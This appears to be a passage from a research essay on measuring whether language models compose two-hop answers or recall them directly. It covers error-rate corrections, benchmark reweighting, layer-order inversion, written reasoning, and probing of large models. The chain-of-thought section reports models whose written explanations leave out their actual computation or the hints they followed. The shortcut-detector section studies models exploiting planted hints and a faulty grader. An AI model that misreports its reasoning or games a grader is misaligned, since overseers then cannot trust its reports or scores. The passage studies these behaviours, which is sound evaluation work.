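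| Answers labelled composed | Estimated composed answers | 95% interval | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 600 | 182 | 152–214 | 15–21% |
| 60 of 600 | 2 | 0–25 | 0–2.5% |

The interval would exclude zero only if the method labelled at least 75 answers as composed. Much smaller reference sets would still be useful when composition is common. With 175 items of each kind, the first interval would widen only to 141–220. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of reference items between the two groups. Here the rule would give about 1.8 direct items for every composed one, because most of the answers are direct.

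*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for model graders, and other recent studies have used it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the labelled share fell below the false positive rate of 3.2%. Because comments on the same paper are related, they computed intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Many questions in a two-hop benchmark similarly share a bridge entity, so treating them as independent could make the interval too narrow.

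The correction can also produce impossible rates when the reference set is tiny. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often recommended titles match a real catalogue. For one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### When the error rates don't carry over

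These intervals assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the benchmark as in the reference sets, but the mix of composed and direct answers can differ. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the mix differs, while several alternatives don't. This matters because researchers don't yet know the benchmark's mix, so they can't match a reference set to it.

The error rates are a bigger concern because they come only from the clear-cut items, which make up less than half of LLaMA 2 7B's correct answers. In its written reasoning, the model could name the bridge entity of every composed item, so those entities may have been unusually easy to detect. In the remaining items, mapping the whole question directly to the answer might produce a different internal signal, as might using both composition and a shortcut.

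The corrected score is quite sensitive to such differences. With 200 of 600 correct answers labelled composed, other error rates would give:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated composed answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.878 | 0.950 | 205 | 21% |
| 0.878 | 0.903 | 182 | 18% |
| 0.878 | 0.800 | 118 | 12% |
| 0.878 | 0.700 | 35 | 3% |
| 0.700 | 0.903 | 235 | 24% |

The range from 3% to 24% is far wider than the statistical interval of 15–21%. Until someone measures the error rates on ordinary items, a table like this would show the uncertainty more accurately than the interval alone.

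Even perfect accuracy on a reference set may not carry over to other questions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but that differences in task format entirely explained the result. If sensitivity and specificity were both measured as 1, the Rogan-Gladen formula would leave the labelled share unchanged, no matter how many labels were wrong on questions in another format.

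For model-graded tests, people can check a random sample of the answers. Lee and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two responses, and found that their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. People can't check composition this way, because nobody can tell from an ordinary answer about Imagine which route the model took. PPI++, an alternative correction that is more stable when labels are poor, can't be used for the same reason, since it needs true labels for a sample of the tested model's own answers.

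Correcting labels with shared error rates can also make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one model grader's labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those labels with a shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points.

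The same thing could happen with item labels. Suppose two models each compose 182 of 600 correct answers, but the labelling method has a specificity of 0.903 on the first and 0.80 on the second. If a researcher corrects both counts using the method's error rates on the first model, the second model appears to have composed 237 answers and scores 24% instead of 18%.

Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model before using the correction. J is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for uninformative ones. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. On the clear-cut items, the Attribute Rate Ratio has a high and fairly stable J of 0.75–0.81 across the models tested. For the logit lens in Ye and colleagues' small transformers, J would be only about 0.07, because the lens detected the bridge entity almost as often during memorisation as afterwards.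 An error of one percentage point in the labelled share would then change the corrected share by about 15 points.

### Reweighting by relation type

One correction needs no internal signal at all. A benchmark's overall score is an average over its types of question:

score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ...

where a is the accuracy on each type and the weights w add up to 1. If a researcher pools all the items, each type's weight is just its share of them.

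In SOCRATES, those shares are extremely uneven. A single relation type, which asks who won a prize or tournament in the year a person was born, supplies 4,484 of the 7,232 items, or 62%. Questions with a year as the bridge entity make up 96% of the dataset, and those with a country make up only 2% (166 items). If the two kinds of bridge entity had equal weight, GPT-4o's overall score would rise from 7.6% to

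0.5 × 84.5% + 0.5 × 5.7% = 45.1%

Neither 7.6% nor 45.1% is the model's true ability to compose, because both depend on how the question types are weighted. The uneven weights are mostly a side effect of the co-occurrence filter, which removed most of the country questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues had already reduced the number of year questions because those outweighed the rest, and they recommend analysing each type separately. Equal weights are just as arbitrary unless there is a reason to care equally about countries and years. Someone building a system could weight each type by how often its users ask that kind of question.

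Reweighting also makes the score less precise. Half the weight in the 45.1% score comes from at most 166 country questions, and that half alone gives the score a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Giving all 17 relation types equal weight would reduce precision much more, because one type has only two items, and each would determine almost 3% of the score.

Fixing the weights helps when comparing versions of a test. When Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a version of SOCRATES without the safeguards against shortcuts, they kept almost the same mix of relation types, so the mix is unlikely to explain the threefold difference in scores.

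Reweighting doesn't show how the model reached a given answer. To combine it with item labels, a researcher would estimate the number of composed answers for each relation type, divide by the number of items of that type, and apply the chosen weights. This requires reliable error rates for each type, which the existing studies don't report.

### Should a direct answer count?

Someone who asks about the spouse of the performer of Imagine wants the answer "Yoko Ono". If the score is meant to predict how often a model gives useful answers to questions like those in the benchmark, all 600 correct answers should count. Removing credit for direct answers would make the prediction less accurate.

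A model that answers directly may have done more than memorise some wording. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text the system has seen before, which typically works only if the wording changes little. They warn against treating every correct recall as memorisation. An association between Imagine and Ono that holds across many rewordings is knowledge by this standard, even if the model never retrieves Lennon.

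The case against counting direct answers is that researchers often use multi-hop scores to judge whether a model can combine facts, including pairs that nobody has put together before. A direct association between a song and its singer's spouse can't help if the song came out last week and the marriage was reported somewhere else. If most of the 600 correct answers came from familiar pairings, a score of 60% would greatly overstate how well the model is likely to do on new combinations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) supports evaluating a model's mechanism for this kind of reason, but only with reliable and reproducible methods.

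In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) argue that benchmarks should require evidence about mechanisms alongside accuracy. Their demonstration is the closest published example of reporting an accuracy score together with a label for each item based on the model's internal signals, although the task is translating English requests into database queries. They trained two copies of a small model, one with the database's column names in the prompt and one without. The first got 99.1% of table and column names right. The second, still without the column names at test time, got 93.5% right, so it must have relied on patterns in its training data.

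They then tested both models on 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one column name. To pass, an item had to meet three conditions:

- Changing the name changed the model's preference between two answers by a minimum amount.
- Restoring the original hidden state at that position, in a single layer, recovered at least 90% of the change.
- The layer that worked best across all the items was among those that worked for this one.

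The first model passed on 76% of items and the second on 59%. This gap is larger than the gap in accuracy, but 59% is very high for a model that never saw column names in its training prompts. If the first model always uses the intended mechanism and the second never does, the test has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.41. That gives a Youden's J of 0.17, far too low for labelling single items. The first model may not always use the mechanism, so the true sensitivity could be higher, but the specificity would still be 0.41. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating on tasks with known mechanisms.

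Even with accurate labels, a score that counts only composed answers would create some odd incentives. A model trained on a page linking Imagine with Ono may start to answer directly and lose a point, even though it can still combine the two facts. Developers could also train a model to produce the signal that earns the label, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans did with Llama 3 8B, without making it better at composing.

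To measure how well a model combines new facts, it's better to change the questions than to subtract points afterwards. Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented entities and added complete but wrong chains of evidence to the documents. Deleting the evidence for a hop then made a correct answer wrong 94.4% of the time, up from 27.4%, while the models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the questions correctly. The gap between the highest and lowest model scores also grew, from 2.6 percentage points on the original questions to 15 on the new ones. For questions answered from memory, the nearest equivalent is to teach the model an invented first fact, as in the experiment with Nadia and Scala. Corrected scores would be most useful for existing benchmarks of real facts, where the direct associations are already in the model.

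## Do the signals carry over to longer chains, supplied documents, written reasoning and larger models?

Most of the evidence on bridge detection comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, answering two-hop questions from memory without writing out steps. Many benchmarks have questions with more than two hops or supply documents, and the strongest models are far larger and usually reason in writing. Each difference changes what we can infer from a readable bridge entity.

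### Longer chains

If a model works through a question one hop at a time, the bridge entities should become readable before the answer does. *Layer-Order Inversion*, from January 2026, tested this on MQuAKE questions of two to four hops. The researchers kept questions that GPT-J or Llama 3 8B answered correctly along with every single-hop question. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. These are the averages for the first bridge entity, read at the end of the head entity's name, and for the answer, read at the end of the question:

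| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did. The paper calls this layer-order inversion. GPT-J's averages don't show it.

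The paper reports no inversion on two-hop questions. That is true of the averages but not of individual items. For Llama 3, the researchers also counted the items in which both entities were readable:

| Hops | Items | Answer readable first | Same layer | Bridge entity readable first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 5% | 57% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

A method that labels an item as composed only if the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer would label 43% of the two-hop items and 80% of the four-hop items as direct. It would do so even if Llama 3 had composed all of these answers.

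Detecting the answer at an earlier layer than the bridge entity doesn't show that the model skipped the bridge entity. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a trace of the answer at layer 4 can't come from a bridge entity that the model first computes at layer 5. But the final answer may still depend mostly on that bridge entity and little on the early trace. The bridge entity may also have been present before Patchscopes could read it.

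Some of the early readings are probably chance matches. According to the paper, Patchscopes produces random text from the earliest layers, and this text often names common entities, such as countries and cities, that can happen to be in the chain. To reduce these matches, the researchers kept only the outputs most similar to the question. With the strictest filters, the average gap on Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. On three-hop questions, the order of the two entities looks close to random.

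The researchers explain inversion with a recall-and-extract account. Early layers recall many related entities at once, with varying strength, and attention in later layers picks out the one that answers the question. Recall happens at every position, so by the end of the question the accumulated wording may already suggest an answer. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, of which the two main ones are

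P(answer) ≈ P(hop by hop) × P(each hop succeeds) + P(direct) × P(direct recall succeeds)

This would explain why direct recall might matter more in longer chains. Suppose the model works hop by hop on 80% of questions, with each hop succeeding 80% of the time, and otherwise tries to recall the answer directly, which succeeds half the time. On two-hop questions, working hop by hop produces a correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51 and direct recall with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so direct recall supplies 16% of the correct answers. On four-hop questions, the hop-by-hop probability falls to 0.33, and direct recall's share rises to 23% if it still succeeds half the time.

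The causal evidence for the account is mixed. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the end of the question did more damage to the correct answer than corrupting the head entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. The same corruption did much less damage in Llama 3. So Llama 3, which has the clearest inversion, seems to depend little on what its early layers recall at the end of the question, while GPT-J depends on it more but shows no inversion on average. The researchers describe this part of their account as a hypothesis.

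Longer chains also need more than one label. In "the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born", the bridge entities are Lennon, Ono and Japan, and the answer is Tokyo. A model could go directly from the song to Ono and then compose the last two hops. It can use or skip each of the three bridge entities, which gives eight possible patterns. A separate label for each would describe the pattern, but a method that detects each bridge entity 88% of the time, independently, would find all three in only 68% of fully composed answers (0.88³).

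### Supplied documents

In benchmarks such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the model gets passages along with the question. One passage might report that John Lennon recorded Imagine, another that he married Yoko Ono, and several more might be irrelevant. Because Lennon's name is in the prompt, it will be readable from the hidden states where it appears, whether or not the model connects the two passages. It may also be readable later, just because the text keeps mentioning him.

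A fairer test would compare Lennon with someone the passages mention equally often, such as Paul McCartney. If a decoder ranks Lennon much higher than McCartney at the end of the question, the model has probably done more than register the names. But Lennon might still rank higher because his name appears near Ono's.

The prompt can also supply the facts without naming the intermediate result. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 chains of equations with random numbers and invented variable names. To reach the answer, the model had to calculate an intermediate value that was not in the prompt. In 82% of correctly answered cases, that value was among the top two numbers read from the hidden states. Detecting the intermediate value in this kind of question is about as meaningful as detecting a fact recalled from memory.

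Research on questions with supplied documents has usually relied on behavioural tests. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) defines disconnected reasoning as answering without using the information in one part of the evidence to select and use information in the other. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) describes a test for this on HotpotQA. The experimenter asks each question twice, each time with only one of the two supporting passages, and combines the model's two outputs. If the combination gives the correct result, the model didn't need to connect the passages. For example, a model that sees only the passage about Lennon's marriage might answer "Yoko Ono" because the passage mentions no other spouse.

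Like deleting part of a question, this shows only that the model could have answered without connecting the passages. A modern model may also recall the missing fact, who performed "Imagine", from memory. That was less of a problem for the smaller systems of 2020.

Guessing is another source of correct answers. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tended to fall to random guessing when a prompt contained distracting premises. A three-layer transformer they trained on such problems also guessed at random for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. If a model composes a share p of its answers and otherwise guesses among k candidates,

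accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k

In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, the prompt offers three possible years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy when the prompt contained no background text, which gives p = 0.25. Half of their correct answers would then be lucky guesses, produced by neither composition nor an association between the head entity and the answer.

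Newer models have much less trouble with distractors, at least when the format is simple. The open models that Detkov and colleagues tested made no errors with 16 decoy chains in the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and over 75% of the four-hop ones. Greenblatt notes that a model can do this by matching strings, without knowing any of the facts.

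Internal labels are also less necessary when documents supply the facts, because the experimenter can change the facts without editing the model, as Yun and colleagues did. But a model that doesn't use the changed passages may still compose its answer from facts it learned in training. A label for this kind of benchmark therefore has to record where each fact came from and whether the model combined the facts.

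### Written reasoning

Once a model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", every later hidden state may reflect the name. Brauer and colleagues compared three ways of solving 500 chains of equations. When DeepSeek V3 answered immediately, the intermediate values appeared in order across the layers at the answer position. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. A detector that finds Lennon at that point may only be detecting that the model is about to write his name. It is more useful to change the written name and check whether the answer changes to match.

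A correct written chain doesn't prove that the model used it. The model may have Ono ready as the answer before it starts writing, then produce the sentences that normally lead there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe several cases in which the written account and the internal computation differ:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using features that work like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits and left this out.
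- When a prompt contained an answer as a hint, models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.
- Some models make an error in an early step and then use the correct value later without mentioning the correction.

The last pattern is the easiest to use as evidence. If a model writes that Paul McCartney performed Imagine and still answers Yoko Ono, it didn't get her name from the step it wrote. It may have gone directly from the song to Ono or composed the answer through Lennon internally.

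Written text can also help the model answer without serving as a reasoning step. The recall-and-extract account in *Layer-Order Inversion* treats a written bridge entity as extra context that makes the answer easier to recall. By that account, writing "John Lennon" adds a second strong cue for Ono, and the model may answer by a different route than it would have without writing the name. This matters for Yang, Sun and colleagues' composed set, which relied partly on written reasoning to identify cases where the model composes without writing out the steps.

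### Detecting an answer that comes too early

One way to find out whether a model needed its written steps is to interrupt it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, published a detector in September 2026 that measures how soon a model commits to an answer:

1. Cut off the written reasoning after each step and add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer.
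2. Take the model's probabilities for the next token and add up p log p over the vocabulary. The result is close to zero when the model favours one token and strongly negative when it is undecided. A model that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another scores −0.06, and one that divides its probability evenly among ten tokens scores −2.3.
3. Plot this confidence over the course of the reasoning and measure the area under the curve. A model that commits early gets a larger area, which the method treats as a sign of a shortcut.

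To get reference labels, the researchers planted shortcuts in maths and code problems. In one condition, they added a statement to the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. In another, they trained models on prompts with a concealed hint, such as a question number that matched the correct answer. In the third, they trained models with a faulty grader, which for maths also accepted any answer divisible by 5.

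They labelled a response as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty grader. To check, they ran the model again without the hint, or regraded the same answer with a correct grader. The table gives the range of results across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1.

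| Task | Source of the shortcut | Detector's AUROC | Detector's F1 | F1 for GPT-4o reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Stated hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Maths | Concealed hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Maths | Faulty grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Code | Stated hint | 0.64–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Code | Concealed hint | 0.69–0.77 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 |
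| Code | Faulty grader | 0.70–0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.38–0.52 |

The detector clearly beats a reader who sees only the text, except on code with a stated hint, where it is only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues think code is harder because the answers are longer, which makes it harder to estimate the model's commitment from one token.

These labels have a better basis than the behavioural filters for two-hop questions, because the experimenters planted the shortcut and could remove it. Removing the association between Imagine and Ono from a pretrained model is much harder. But the labels miss cases where a model copied the hint even though it could have solved the problem, because it would still answer correctly without the hint.

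A more basic obstacle to using the detector on two-hop questions is that a model that composes the answer internally will also be confident before it writes anything. Early commitment shows that the model didn't need the written steps, but not whether it reached Ono through Lennon or directly. The detector would therefore probably flag many questions that strong models can answer by latent composition.

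### How far the strongest models get without writing

Greenblatt's results show how common such questions might be. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, compared with 46% and 18% without them. These filler tokens carry no information about the question but give the model more positions at which to compute. Filler also raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

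The questions limit shortcuts in several ways. Most of them, like the Tesla question, join otherwise unrelated facts through a number. The templates allow many possible intermediate values, and they also have many possible answers, which limits guessing. The dataset leaves out overly familiar first hops, such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson.

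The limit on guessing works well for high scores and poorly for low ones. Suppose a model could get 5% of questions right by always giving the most common answer. Guesses would then make up about 4% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct two-hop answers, but as much as 70% of Opus 4's correct three-hop answers, because it scored only 7% on those questions.

Gemini's results are also uncertain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. To discourage reasoning, Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

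Models released since then can apparently follow longer chains. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with no reasoning tokens. One group of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a capital city's airport bears, and each version of the question describes that city less directly:

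| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test is informal, and repeated attempts at one prompt are weak evidence about other questions. A relation-object shortcut is also possible, since few capitals have an airport named after an inventor and a model might recognise the airport without tracing the river. But a model that ignored the first part of the question should do about equally well on every version, whereas Astra's accuracy fell from 100%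 to 20%.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, also from September 2026, reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 items in a task called n-hop lookup, with up to ten hops.

Subramani suggests that Astra does well because it is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, writing the same month, treated reports about the design as rumours. If the reports are right, a labelling rule based on layer numbers would also have to specify the pass, since Lennon, for example, might become readable at layer 9 on the second pass but not the first.

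### Which models can outsiders look inside?

Outside researchers can't apply any of these internal methods to closed models such as Astra and Gemini 3 Pro, because the developers don't share the weights or hidden states. They can label a closed model's answers only with behavioural tests, which rely on prompts and outputs. Anthropic's researchers have read intermediate steps inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and swapped them inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody outside the company can repeat that work on the same models.

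Brauer and colleagues tried bridge detection on DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), which seem to be the largest open models tested this way. Both use only some of their parameters for each token (about 37 billion and 32 billion), so by that measure they are smaller than Llama 3 70B.

One of their tasks is a true two-hop question with a hidden bridge entity. To give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, for example, the model has to identify Chandigarh first. Few texts would state that letter, so most correct answers are probably composed, though a model can sometimes guess a common final letter. The researchers added filler tokens after the question, which raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. They then applied the logit lens at the filler positions in the upper half of the model, subtracted each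 token's average probability across examples, and summed the results.

The bridge entity was among the top two words for 67% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 62% of Kimi K2's. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a judge and guessed the concept from the top 50 tokens, the figures rose to 93% and 90%. But some of its guesses may have relied on its own knowledge. In a control on another task, adding two facts such as atomic numbers, the researchers replaced both correct numbers in the token list with random ones. The judge still scored 39% for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2, presumably because it could work out the numbers from element names that remained in the list. The rates without a judge are therefore safer estimates of what can be read directly from the hidden states. These rates also cover only correct answers that the model probably composed, so they don't measure specificity.

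Interventions also affected these models, but rarely replaced the answer. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, Brauer and colleagues copied in what the model had stored at the filler positions while processing a question about a different fact. The answer implied by the copied fact rose from an average rank of 96 to 11, but became the model's output only 13% of the time. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could partly recover the original fact. Changing a bridge entity's rank is useful evidence about questions on average, but to label one question, a researcher would need to know how large a rise to expect if the model had composed the answer.

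Filler may also change the process the researcher is trying to measure. In DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8% without filler. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in the same layer, as the model began to read from the filler instead. On the two-fact sums, the separate facts were only weakly readable without filler. Adding dots after a benchmark question might therefore make the bridge entity easier to find, but the label would describe how the model answers with the dots, which may differ from how it answers without them.
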